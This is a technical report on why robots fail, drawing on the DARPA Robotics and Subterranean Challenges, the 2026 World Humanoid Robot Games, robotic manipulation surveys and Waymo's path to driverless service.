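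All three teams used Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, Atlas. WPI-CMU's Atlas had a mean time between failures of hours or, at most, days, no clear improvement on the rescue robots that Carlson and Murphy had studied a decade earlier. The worst part was its new electric forearms, which overheated and shut down, and rarely both worked at once. Even so, WPI-CMU and MIT had planned to hold the drill with two hands. IHMC used one hand and completed the drill task on both days.

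Falls made the hardware problems worse. Most of the humanoids fell, and no biped got up after falling. Atlas was top-heavy, and its arms were too weak to push it up reliably. A fall on the first day broke one of the MIT robot's forearms, and the team did worse on the second day because the damage was hard to repair.

The robots also did little to steady themselves. Some braced against the car while getting out, but none held the stair rail or put a hand on a wall or door frame. Every new contact changes the equations this type of controller has to solve, so programmers avoided contacts that would have made the task mechanically easier. IHMC also avoided the handrail because faulty wrist sensors gave its robot poor control of how hard it pushed.

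The radio link caused trouble even where DARPA had promised full service. On the second day, WPI-CMU lost contact for at least six minutes while its robot stood in front of the stairs. CHIMP apparently lost contact while driving and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues think CHIMP could easily have stopped the car by itself if its programmers had planned for a lost link.

### How WPI-CMU's robot stayed upright

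WPI-CMU scored 14 of 16 points over the two days and was the only team to attempt every task without a fall or a reset. It lost both points on the drill task, one because of a design error in the program and the other because of a broken forearm. In *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues explain how the team avoided falls and resets. The robot took one 40 cm step every four seconds, slowly enough to pause at any point, and its software checked for signs that it was about to push itself over.

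The detector builds on the *capture point*, which is roughly the spot where a moving robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. Let *c* be the position of the robot's centre of mass, projected onto the ground, *v* its horizontal velocity and *z* its height, with *g* for gravity. The capture point is then

*c* + *v*√(*z*/*g*).

The faster the robot moves, the further ahead the point lies. This formula ignores anything that pushes on the robot, which matters a great deal when the robot is leaning on a drill. The team's method accounts for such pushes in four steps.

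1. **Estimate the outside force.** The software treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum, balanced over the centre of pressure *p* under its feet. With nothing pushing on it, its centre of mass should accelerate at (*c* − *p*)*g*/*z*. If it accelerates differently, either something is pushing or the software has the robot's weight distribution wrong. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with noisy measurements, expresses the discrepancy as a distance Δ. A horizontal force *F* on a robot of mass *m* adds *Fz*/(*mg*) to Δ.
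2. **Correct the capture point.** The software adds Δ, which gives *c* + *v*√(*z*/*g*) + Δ.
3. **Freeze.** The robot can balance as long as this corrected point stays within the area that its feet enclose. The team marked out a smaller safe region inside that area. When the point leaves the region, the software cancels all planned arm movements and holds the robot's pose, while the balance controller keeps running.
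4. **Let the operator recover.** The freeze gives the operator time to see what has happened and to move the robot out of danger.

Suppose a 150 kg robot has its centre of mass one metre above the ground and is drifting backwards at 10 cm per second, while a wall pushes it the same way with a force of 60 newtons. The ordinary capture point lies 3.2 cm behind the centre of mass. The push adds 4.1 cm, so the corrected point lies 7.3 cm behind. If the safe region ended at 6 cm, only the corrected point would trigger a freeze.

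Other warning signs worked less well. Warnings based on the position of the centre of mass came too late because position leaves out velocity, and the centre of pressure was so noisy that it caused too many false alarms.

During the second run in the Finals, the robot's right forearm failed just as it began to cut. The loose forearm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the robot, and the operator recovered it. The team lost the point but could continue to the next task. At the rehearsal, the padded cage around the robot's head had caught on the door frame as it stepped sideways. The software detected the sideways force and kept both feet on the ground until the operator took over. In the recovery formula, the detector raised *d*, the chance of detecting a failure, and a person supplied *r*, the repair.

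The team switched the method off while the robot climbed out of the car, where it was hard to estimate the robot's position relative to the vehicle. Detecting a fall is also harder during walking, because the capture point moves with every step. On the first day the robot put a foot across two cinder blocks. The software missed the mistake, but the operators spotted it and stopped the robot. IHMC relied on a simpler alarm, which beeped when the capture point was about 2 cm off and stopped the arms at 4 cm, and this also prevented some falls.

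WPI-CMU had no resets, but an operator repeatedly rescued the robot by remote control. The result shows how much a robot gains from stopping early when a competent person is on call. It is weaker evidence of what the robot could have done alone. Atkeson and colleagues write that no robot in the contest could have coped with a real site such as Fukushima.

### Searching underground

The Subterranean Challenge required far more autonomy. Each team sent a group of robots into an underground course it had never seen, to find what DARPA called artefacts, such as backpacks, mobile phones, gas leaks and dummies representing survivors. A team earned a point for identifying an artefact correctly and reporting its position to within 5 metres. Only one person, the human supervisor, could control the robots or see their data during a run.

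The final took place in a cavern in Kentucky in September 2021. Eight teams with physical robots each had 60 minutes to find 40 artefacts. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) gives the results. CERBERUS, a group of universities and companies from several countries, tied at 23 points with a team led by CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, and won because it had scored its last point earlier. The top two teams therefore each found a little over half of the artefacts. MARBLE scored 18, Explorer 17, CoSTAR 13, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB 7, and Coordinated Robotics and Robotika 2 each.

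Rock blocks radio signals, so a robot that goes round a few corners soon loses contact. Teams tried to extend the network by having robots drop small relay stations as they went. The CERBERUS team also parked a rover underground with an optical fibre running back to the surface (Tranzatto, Mascarich and colleagues, 2022, *CERBERUS*).

CSIRO's experience in the earlier rounds shows why teams needed autonomy as well as better radio. Hudson, Talbot and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing*, report that at the first round, in a mine in 2019, the operators preferred to steer by setting waypoints, which needs a working link. The network was unreliable, and robots damaged the relay stations by driving over them. The operators spent much of their time on radio faults, and the team located 11 of 80 artefacts. The team then stopped developing its own radio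 system, bought one, and put its effort into autonomy.

At the next round, in an unfinished nuclear plant in 2020, CSIRO's robots explored beyond radio range and drove back to deliver their findings. One travelled 1,337 metres and saw seven artefacts, mostly while out of radio range. The total rose only to 15 of 80, though on a different kind of course. CSIRO's operator could still choose between teleoperation, waypoints, directed autonomy and full autonomy, according to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022).

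### Robots that got stuck out of contact

Nobody can help a robot that gets into trouble out of radio range. CERBERUS let its robots explore for 5 to 13 minutes before turning back, so a robot could be away for up to 26 minutes.

DARPA had built moving obstacles into the course, and one of them blocked the path of ANYmal 1, one of CERBERUS's four-legged robots. After some time without progress, a watchdog program triggered a retreat along the route the robot had taken, but the obstacle blocked that too. The software allowed only the supervisor to cancel a retreat, and the supervisor had no signal there and did not know the robot was stuck, so it stayed there until the end of the run. ANYmal 4 got stuck the same way within radio range, and the supervisor freed it with a new command.

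The fault in ANYmal 1 lay in how its software rules combined. Each rule made sense separately, and nothing on the robot was broken. A similar problem slowed ANYmal 4 at two traffic cones. One program planned a path between them, and another rejected it because the gap was too narrow. The second program had no way to send the reason to the first, so the cycle repeated several times. Tranzatto and colleagues report that the winning team's four walking robots were in operation for between 31% and 69% of their time on the course.

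### Lost positions and missed objects

A robot underground has no GPS, so it must work out its position from its own sensors, a task roboticists call localisation. Errors build up as the robot travels, and an error of more than 5 metres loses the point.

CERBERUS used a program to merge the robots' maps into one, mainly by matching visual details. In a long, blank white corridor, the program had nothing to match, and the merged map came out skewed. The program also became too slow to use, so the supervisor relied on each robot's own estimate instead. When the team reprocessed the recordings with SuperPoint, a different method for picking out visual details, the map improved significantly.

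CoSTAR, a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, tried to guard against such failures with redundancy. *An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that estimate their motion in several ways at once, using laser scanners, ordinary and thermal cameras, radar and the movement of their wheels or legs. A supervising program checks the estimates, restarts any method that seems to be malfunctioning and combines the others according to their quality. The methods seldom all fail at once. CoSTAR still came fifth, so estimating motion reliably was not enough to win.

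Finding the artefacts was a separate problem. In *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023) trace what happened to all 40 artefacts in the run of MARBLE, a University of Colorado team. Its robots never got near 15 of them. Of the 25 they came close to, the team scored 18, reported one too far from its true position and never reported six. Eleven of the artefacts it scored were visible to a camera. The robots' software missed five of these, but the supervisor spotted them in the video.

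### Terrain

MARBLE's robots missed the 15 unexplored artefacts because of narrow passages, slippery ground and stairs leading down. Their laser scanners did not cover a steep enough downward angle for the robots to recognise a staircase from the top. The narrow passages were a problem partly because the team had set the planning software to leave generous margins. Similarly, CSIRO's robots often overlooked narrow doorways in 2020 because their maps were too coarse, which put six more artefacts out of reach. CSIRO's large tracked robot was physically able to cross one barrier, but its software prevented it from trying.

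This kind of caution does prevent accidents. None of CERBERUS's four walking robots fell in the final, but their settings were so cautious that they kept one from climbing a staircase. In CSIRO's tests in natural caves, vehicles rolled over several times. The team blamed slipping, ground that gave way, and operators who steered without understanding the terrain. Its overwhelming impression was that the robots navigated the caves more reliably on their own than when a person steered them with a joystick.

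MARBLE lost two of its four robots during the final. One, a four-legged Spot, slipped on wet-looking rock where many people who later walked the course also fell. The sudden movement upset its localisation, which added a long, winding, nonexistent corridor to the map. The other, a wheeled robot, stopped when its hardware failed, and the team concluded that its computer needed better protection from vibration. The four robots worked for a combined 2.9 hours or so before they broke down or the run ended, which is about one mission-ending failure every 90 minutes. Two failures are too few for a firm rate, but this is well below the eight hours between failures that Carlson and Murphy found in 2003.

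### One person and too many messages

MARBLE published every occasion on which its supervisor took manual control after launch:

| Minute of the run | Robot | Duration | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Spot | 4 min | Enter a narrow cave corridor | Succeeded |
| 21 | Spot | 10 min | Get through fog in a tunnel | Succeeded |
| 35 | Wheeled robot | 24 s | Keep it from leaving the course | Succeeded |
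| 39 | Spot | 3 min 20 s | Walk down stairs | Failed: weak signal |
| 49 | Wheeled robot | 21 s | Keep it from leaving the course | Succeeded |

These five interventions took 18 minutes of the hour, an average of one for every 35 minutes of robot work. The two in the corridor and the fog led to eight of the team's 18 points, and the two at the exit were precautions. MARBLE's robots were highly autonomous by the standards of 2021, but a fleet that needs a person for 18 minutes an hour leaves that person little time for anything else.

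The supervisor also had to check the robots' reports. MARBLE failed to report six artefacts, and detections of three of them had reached the supervisor, who was too busy to notice. CERBERUS had set its gas alarm to go off at 1,500 parts per million of carbon dioxide, half of DARPA's official figure, to catch leaks from further away. One robot then sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The supervisor had to work through them while directing the other robots, and the team scored nothing between minutes 15 and 33.

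In one run in 2020, CSIRO's ground robots sent 13.3 detections a minute, which overwhelmed the operator. The team raised its detection thresholds and cut the rate to between five and seven a minute. In later cave tests, it missed an artefact because a threshold was too high.

Carnegie Mellon members of Explorer reached similar conclusions in *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues, 2024). They recall that helpers had to remind their operator of tasks that were due, and they quote DARPA's analysis of the final, which found that "the human teammate is often the critical performance limiter". Their later design shows the operator only the commands that are currently valid. It also has a single switch that sets which program may steer the robot, so that two programs or two operators cannot send it conflicting commands.

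### Which failures better learning could have prevented

Engineers hand-wrote most of the rules these robots followed. A robot in 2026 is more likely to run a learned policy, which would help with some of the failures more than others.

| Cause | Examples | Would a better learned policy have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Atlas's forearms, MARBLE's computer | Rarely |
| Perception | 4 cm error in ground height, blank corridor, overlooked artefacts | Often |
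| Control | Longer drill bit, changed friction, no use of handrails | Often |
| Software | ANYmal 1's retreat rule, bugs in the Atlas teams' code | Sometimes |
| Human | Operator errors, overload, badly chosen thresholds | Indirectly |

The case for learning is strongest for control failures. An engineer has to foresee a longer drill bit or a slippery floor, whereas a learned policy can train on thousands of variations of both. It can also learn to lean on a wall without anyone writing equations for each contact. CERBERUS already had a learned walking controller in 2021, and its record of no falls is encouraging, although careful route planning partly explains it. Training helps only if it includes the right variations, and it cannot give a robot grip on rock where even people slip.

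Many perception failures also look preventable. MARBLE's supervisor recognised five objects in compressed video that the robot's software had missed in sharper images, so the images contained enough information. But several teams already used neural networks to find artefacts, and CERBERUS partly blamed its own network's weakness on a shortage of labelled training images. More and better training data would have helped more than switching to learned detection. However, no policy could have detected a staircase that was outside the scanner's view.

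It is harder to judge whether learning would have prevented the software faults. A robot that learned what to do at a blocked path would not have needed the rule that trapped ANYmal 1, but it might still have repeated a hopeless plan, as GPT-6 Astra did in the simulated tabletop tasks. Every learned policy also needs ordinary code to start it, feed it sensor data and pass on its commands. CERBERUS found a delay of up to half a second between planning a path and following it that helped pin one robot against a scaffolding pole for 20 seconds. The same delay would have affected a learned planner.

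The hardware would have failed under any control policy. At most, a policy could have made Atlas use its forearms more gently or finish the drill task with whichever forearm still worked.

Better policies would reduce human error mainly by giving people less to do. Operators would not make mistakes placing footsteps if the robot did it for them, and supervisors would have more time for real alarms if they received fewer false ones. In 2021, however, removing the person would have done more harm than good. MARBLE's supervisor lost three artefacts because of overload but gained eight by steering by hand.

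## Why do robots move around more reliably than they handle objects?

In DARPA's underground contest, a robot scored by finding a backpack and reporting its location, without having to pick it up. Robots in 2026 are still much better at reaching an object than at handling it.

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated autonomous robots on 14 tasks. For each task they took the best robot of any shape and looked at its reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which means success with objects, places or tasks that were not in its training data. They then placed the task at one of five stages:

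- **Early research:** robots have shown only fragments of the task, and nobody has proved the core abilities even in a controlled setting.
- **Significant limits in the laboratory:** individual skills work, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in the laboratory:** robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
- **Pilot:** robots do the real job, in a limited area or under limited conditions.
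- **Production:** robots do the job commercially and meet the safety and quality standards of the trade.

| Task | Stage, February 2026 | Evidence or main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect pipes and seabeds underwater | Production | Years of commercial use, but no published failure rates |
| Pick and place varied warehouse items | Production | Amazon's Vulcan, Boston Dynamics' Stretch |
| Deliver food at least 500 metres | Pilot | Paid deliveries in small zones; wheeled robots sometimes get stuck |
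| Carry a person through a large building | Pilot | Self-driving wheelchairs at an airport; no robot does every part |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated | About 95% accuracy for an hour, at a quarter of a worker's speed |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated | Worked in new homes, though often not on the first try |
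| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Robots can use open ports; none has tried a cramped case |
| Insert small objects, such as keys | Significant limits | Three to five times slower than people; no transfer shown |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Spills, and water on the leaves |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Robots do parts of the job, but none does all of it |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits | No robot has closed the bag |
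| Cook simple meals | Early research | Single skills only; people do much of the preparation |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot placed planks while a person drove the screws |

All three navigation tasks (underwater inspection, food delivery and carrying a person) had reached real use, compared with only one of the other 11, warehouse picking. Two reviewers assigned the ratings by judgement, relying heavily on company demonstrations, and inferred that the underwater vehicles were reliable because customers keep using them. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since the underwater one involves no handling. Even so, the gap is too wide for a few doubtful ratings to explain.

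Later evidence strengthens some entries but does not clearly move any task up a stage. Tao (2026) reports in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* that 38 teams competed at housework in a Beijing apartment in August 2026. Their robots had to tidy a living room, fold clothes, wash and hang laundry, and interrupt these chores to bring in a parcel. The winner, from the Chinese company Galbot, worked without human control. This shows tidying and folding outside the laboratory, but not yet in paid work. Figure's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes in September is also far below the 90% that Rivière and Denain think would open a large consumer market. Robots have also improved with small parts. Xiaomi's humanoids fitted nuts with 98% success by July, and a robot from LinkerBot, a maker of robot hands, drove 18 screws in five minutes without help, according to People's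 Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). Neither result shows that the robot could handle unfamiliar parts, which the survey's definition requires.

### What an error of one centimetre does

A wheeled robot 50 cm wide has 15 cm to spare on each side when it drives through the middle of a doorway 80 cm wide. If it is 1 cm off centre, it still has 14 cm on the tighter side. A fraction of a second later, its sensors measure its position again and it steers back towards the centre without having touched anything.

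Now suppose a robot arm has to push a plug into a socket, and the pins fit their holes with half a millimetre to spare on each side. A position error of 1 cm is 20 times too large, so the pins hit the faceplate. The robot also has to get the angle right, because if the pins are 15 mm long, they jam when the plug tilts by more than about four degrees.

Contact also turns a position error into a force. An arm that holds its position stiffly behaves like a strong spring. Suppose it pushes back with 10 newtons for every millimetre it is off target. If its target lies 1 cm behind the faceplate, it presses with 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kg, which could bend a pin or crack the socket. If an engineer softens the arm to half a newton per millimetre, the same error produces a harmless 5 newtons. But if the plug needs a push of 20 newtons to go in, the soft arm has to aim 4 cm past the socket,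 and it is easier to knock off course. People keep the hand loose while they feel for the hole, then stiffen it and push.

Robots can plug in connectors reliably when the setting is favourable. Rivière and Denain cite an experiment in which a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Both robots worked on connectors they could easily reach, whereas the inside of a PC case hides the port and leaves little room for the hand.

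Robots also sometimes have little room for error when moving around, such as when a humanoid steps on a staircase or a delivery robot stops in the middle of a road. These situations are a small part of most journeys, but nearly every useful act of handling depends on contact with an object.

### Friction, softness and touch

To lift an object of mass *m* between two fingers, a robot must squeeze with each finger at a force of at least

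*mg*/(2*μ*),

where *g* is gravity and *μ* is the coefficient of friction between finger and object. A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the glass is dry and *μ* is 0.5, each finger must press with 2.9 newtons. If it is wet and *μ* falls to 0.2, each must press with 7.4. A robot that always squeezes with 5 newtons will hold the dry glass and drop the wet one. It can't just squeeze everything hard, because the grip that secures a heavy box would crush a bag of crisps. A camera does not measure friction directly, so the robot has to guess it from appearance or feel the object start to slip.

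Soft objects are also difficult to handle because every pull changes their shape. A robot can represent a rigid box's position and orientation with six numbers, but no short list of numbers can describe a crumpled shirt. The laundry robots in the survey took about 20 times as long as a person to fold a T-shirt that started inside out.

A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and roughly two dozen degrees of freedom, or independent ways to bend, according to Newman. Some robot hands match that flexibility, with up to 27 degrees of freedom. Some companies have packed thousands of sensors into a single fingertip, but none of those sensors can withstand heavy use. Robot makers have not built a hand that is flexible, sensitive, strong and durable at once, whereas a wheeled robot can cross a room without anything comparable.

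### How robots learned to walk in simulation

Engineers wrote the controllers of the humanoids that fell at DARPA's 2015 contest by hand. Since then many teams have turned to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a computer trains a policy by trial and error, with a score for the outcomes. Most of the trials take place in simulation, typically in these steps:

1. Engineers build a virtual copy of the robot, with its masses, joints, motor limits and sensors.
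2. They run thousands of copies at once, all controlled by the same untrained neural network, and nearly all of them fall over.
3. A program scores each copy, adding points for moving at the requested speed and subtracting them for falling, jerky motion or wasted energy.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to higher scores become more likely, and the cycle repeats.
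5. Engineers load the trained network onto the real robot.

In one hour, 4,000 simulated robots running at normal speed gather more than five months of practice, with no hardware to repair.

The danger is that the network learns to exploit the simulator. Real motors lag, real floors vary, and no model has the robot's weight exactly right. Roboticists call this mismatch the simulation-to-reality gap. The usual remedy is to randomise the physics, so that each virtual robot gets its own friction, mass, motor strength, sensor delay and ground shape, and some get a shove. If *ξ* stands for one such set of conditions and *R*(*θ*, *ξ*) for the score that a network with settings *θ* earns under them, training looks for the settings that maximise

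*J*(*θ*) = the average of *R*(*θ*, *ξ*) over all the random conditions *ξ*.

Friction shows why training on a range of values helps. A foot slips when the sideways force on it, divided by the downward force, exceeds the coefficient of friction, *μ*. A network trained only at a friction of 0.8 may learn a gait that pushes with a ratio of 0.6, which will slip on a real floor where *μ* is 0.5. A network trained on values from 0.3 to 1.2 scores well on average only if it pushes more gently or reacts when a foot starts to slide. Either habit also works on the real floor. Engineers do not need to know the true friction as long as it falls within the range. If the network receives the robot's recent movements as input, it can also learn to tell a slippery floor from a grippy one and adjust.

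Randomising over a very wide range produces an overly cautious gait, and the method doesn't protect against anything the engineers left out. One team working on street-dancing robots recorded more than 20 sets of moves from human dancers, mapped them onto a robot 99 cm tall, trained it in simulation and then moved the policy to the real machine. The simulation had not shown the team where the robot would break. The team's leader says in 央视新闻's *视频丨机器人10秒跑完100米，还会跳高难度“地板动作”！* (2026) that the real robot broke hands and feet and shed parts, and that the team improved the structure after each breakage.

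Training in simulation helps robots less with handling objects than with walking. A walking robot touches the ground at only a few places, and if the simulator gets one contact slightly wrong, the robot can usually correct itself on the next step. A robot hand turning a key touches it at several points that stick and slide within milliseconds, and a small error in simulating any of them can make the hand drop the key instead of turning it. Cloth, food and cables are even harder to simulate.

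### What the 2026 humanoid games showed

The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026, are the best public test of how far this has gone. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) lists 666 teams, 2,056 robots and 51 events, 30 of them sporting and 21 practical. The fastest times fell sharply in a year, as Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) reports:

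| Race | Best time, 2025 | Best time, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26.00 s |

People steered the winners of the two longer races in 2025, according to The Robot Report. The robots were faster in 2026, even though the rules required full autonomy in every sporting event except the 100-metre and 400-metre obstacle races.

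Better learning was only part of the reason. Han Gang, an engineer at the Beijing centre that built the winning sprinter, Tiangong Ultra, told People's Daily that the gains came from stronger joints, more powerful batteries, lighter materials and better control, rather than from a single breakthrough. Beijing News's *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026) reports that the centre's runners also changed how they navigated, following the painted lane lines in 2025 and finding their position on a map in 2026.

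The sprinters also had trouble stopping, which their times don't show. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that several runners, including the champion, hit a padded barrier after the finish. Sparks flew, staff used fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers. According to Hu (2026), in *百米快过博尔特，难逃“翻车”名场面，机器人离满分还有多远？*, developers at the centre said that the robots can slow down and stop in training, and that the barrier was too close to the line. That may well be true, but a robot that cannot stop in the space it has is not ready to run near people. In the 4 × 100 metre relay, only one team finished. A record is the best of many attempts, and the organisers' headline results do not include the number of falls per kilometre.

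Robots have clearly become better at recovering from falls. During an exhibition match at the opening ceremony, Galbot's tennis robot fell, got up quickly and went on playing. Zhang and Chen (2026) report in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* that Guo Yijie, who leads development of Tiangong Ultra, says getting up is part of the robots' training. Zhang and Chen also saw fighting robots get back on their feet with broken arms and legs. Some of these regained their balance but could no longer find their opponents and wandered out of the arena.

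The obstacle races were the sporting events most like crossing rough ground, and the ones where organisers still allowed remote control. Every robot in the 400-metre obstacle final had a human operator, according to 央视新闻's *视频丨从“会走”到“能爬” 机器人400米障碍赛24日完赛* (2026). The course had 16 obstacles, including platforms, tyres and a crawling tunnel. Guo's team had trained its robots to adjust their posture to their surroundings and recover from disturbances, so the operators did not have to control every joint. Still, the result is weak evidence of whether a humanoid could get through a collapsed building by itself.

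Robots did worse when they had to handle objects. A firefighting event took place outdoors at a real fire station on 16 August. Robots had 30 minutes to identify two hazardous substances, find and close three valves, then find an extinguisher and put out a fire, according to *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG* (Sun, 2026). Three of the 12 teams that competed that day finished, as *Robots just held their own (very chaotic) athletic games* (McAllen, 2026) also reports. If the mission is treated as six equally hard steps, a 25% success rate implies about 79% success per step. Rain and changing light disrupted the robots' vision and handling, according to *第二届世界人形机器人运动会模拟消防救援比赛* (IT Home, 2026), and one of the successful robots needed two tries to line up its hand with the extinguisher. The event also tested search and perception, so the nine failures were not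 all failures of grasping. The completion rate was low even though some teams guided their robots with virtual-reality headsets.

The scoring discouraged such help. In the practical events, a teleoperated run counted half as much as a fully autonomous one, and Tao reports that a single human intervention in the housework event made the whole run count as teleoperated. A separate contest for robot hands included picking up beans with tweezers, weighing powder and opening caps, and AGIBOT's hand won seven of the eight gold medals. But medals only rank the entrants and don't show how often each one succeeded. Liu Shaoshan, who directs a robotics centre in Shenzhen, told Zhang and Chen that a sprint of under ten seconds does not show that a robot can work reliably in a factory for eight hours.

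### Moravec's paradox and the shortage of data

Many people explain the weakness of robot hands by Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that engineers found it difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so we do both well without noticing how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and in his view it feels difficult mainly because we are not very good at it.

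Skill at reasoning evidently does not give AI models skill at handling objects. The AI company Anthropic found that general AI models manipulate objects far better when they work through a vision-language-action model, a policy trained to turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, than when they control the arm directly. On most tasks, the policy still did slightly worse with a general model supervising it, although the strongest models helped with tasks that the policy could not do alone.

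The evolutionary explanation fits less well, because Moravec counted mobility among the hard skills. If older skills were harder to engineer, moving around should be harder than using tools, since animals moved long before any had hands. Yet robots became reliable at moving around first. A defender could reply that walking on two legs is fairly recent, but walking on four legs is older, and robots became good at it before humanoids could walk well, which also contradicts the prediction.

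The rival explanation is a shortage of data. Language models learned from a vast store of existing text, as Newman points out, but no comparable record exists of the forces and finger movements people use when they work. If this explanation is right, robots should improve at any task for which somebody finds an easy way to produce training data. Walking fits this pattern, because simulators supplied the data for it.

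The roboticist Benjie Holson set a series of household challenges that he expected robots to fail if they relied on sight alone. Physical Intelligence, an American company that trains general-purpose robot policies, then met several of them without force sensors. Holson had thought that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but he says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that more demonstrations were apparently enough. A person demonstrates a task by teleoperating the robot through it hundreds of times, and the model learns to copy the movements. Rivière and Denain report that most of these tasks took under nine hours of demonstration data each.

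That is good evidence that the robots lacked data, rather than some ancient skill that can't be reproduced. But it covers only particular tasks. Success across the challenges averaged around 52%, the robot with the key was about five times slower than a person, and the company did not show it opening other locks. Google DeepMind's work on shoelaces shows how much more data a robot needs when conditions vary. Its robot laced a shoe 70% of the time from a neat start with 2,000 demonstrations, but 40% of the time from a messy start with 3,000. Long tasks are a further problem. Holson published a harder list in January 2026, but the newsletter Understanding AI notes that even the list's "long horizon" tasks, such as frying an egg, take a person under five minutes, while assembling a bed takes hours.

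The two accounts are partly compatible. Data on handling is scarce largely because contact is hard to simulate, so teams have to collect it on real robots, at the speed of a human operator. Data on walking can be generated in simulation because the physics is simpler. The shortage of data therefore explains more than evolution does, but it is partly a consequence of friction, softness and tight tolerances. Better simulators of contact would ease the shortage, but they would not make fingertip sensors last longer.

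### Why warehouses work

Warehouse picking is the one handling task that has reached production, and it involves the full range of shapes, weights and materials. Amazon's Vulcan picks books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed. It succeeds because Amazon has removed most of the other difficulties. The arm works in a zone that people stay out of, and it can shift only slightly sideways or up and down. It repeats the same short movement all day, moving each item from a storage pod to a compartment, and doesn't need to place anything with millimetre precision.

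Failures also cause little disruption, because a person on call can clear them. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain put the reliability of such systems above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. These are informed estimates, not published counts. Suppose each arm attempts a pick every ten seconds, and one person clears the failures of 20 arms, at 30 seconds each. That person would spend 36 minutes of every hour clearing failures at 99% reliability, but less than four at 99.9%.

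Robots have found a similar niche in commercial laundries. In a 24-hour run, a robot from the American company DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins with 99.4% success and no human intervention. The company's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. A laundry's towels are nearly all alike and arrive at the same table, which makes them easier to handle than their softness would suggest. Household washing mixes sizes, fabrics and fastenings, and some of it is inside out.

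A company can therefore use a robot whose skills transfer poorly to new conditions, as long as the company controls which objects reach the robot and where. Greenhouse owners do something similar when they strip leaves to help a robotic arm pick peppers. Construction firms can do much less of this because a building site's layout changes as the building goes up. So far, construction robots mostly do single steps such as bricklaying, surveying or demolition.

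## How long did driverless cars take to get from demonstration to public service?

Amazon's picking arms work well partly because Amazon controls what reaches them and keeps people away. Driverless cars have neither advantage, since they share the street with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. They are also the only robots working in open surroundings for which we have firm dates for every stage between the first demonstration and mass service.

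| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2004 | DARPA's first desert race: the best vehicle covers 7.3 of 142 miles |
| October 2005 | Second desert race: five vehicles finish 132 miles |
| November 2007 | DARPA's Urban Challenge: six of 11 finalists finish about 60 miles in traffic on a closed air base |
| 2009 | Google starts its self-driving car project, later Waymo |
| October 2015 | First ride on public roads with no driver, in Austin |
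| 2020 | Waymo opens a driverless service to the public in Phoenix |
| October 2026 | Waymo has about 4,000 cars |

The cars improved quickly between races. In 2004, none of the 15 starters completed a tenth of the course. Nineteen months later, a car from Stanford University won the next race in just under seven hours. The 2007 race added junctions, parking and ordinary cars driven by professionals, but no pedestrians.

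Getting from the air base to a public service then took almost 13 years. In the 2015 ride, Steve Mahan, who is blind, travelled alone through Austin in a Google car that had no steering wheel. Like a promotional film, that single trip showed that the car could make the journey, but not how often it would fail. After Phoenix, Waymo opened in San Francisco in 2022, in Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers.

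### The fleets of late 2026

Waymo's public service covered 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and 15 metropolitan areas a month later (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In California alone, the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, but its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

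By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's Safety Impact page. The total three months earlier was just over 220 million (Waymo, June 2026 blog post), so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 (Kalra and Paddock, *Driving to Safety*, RAND, 2016), a distance the 2026 fleet covers in about two and a half days.

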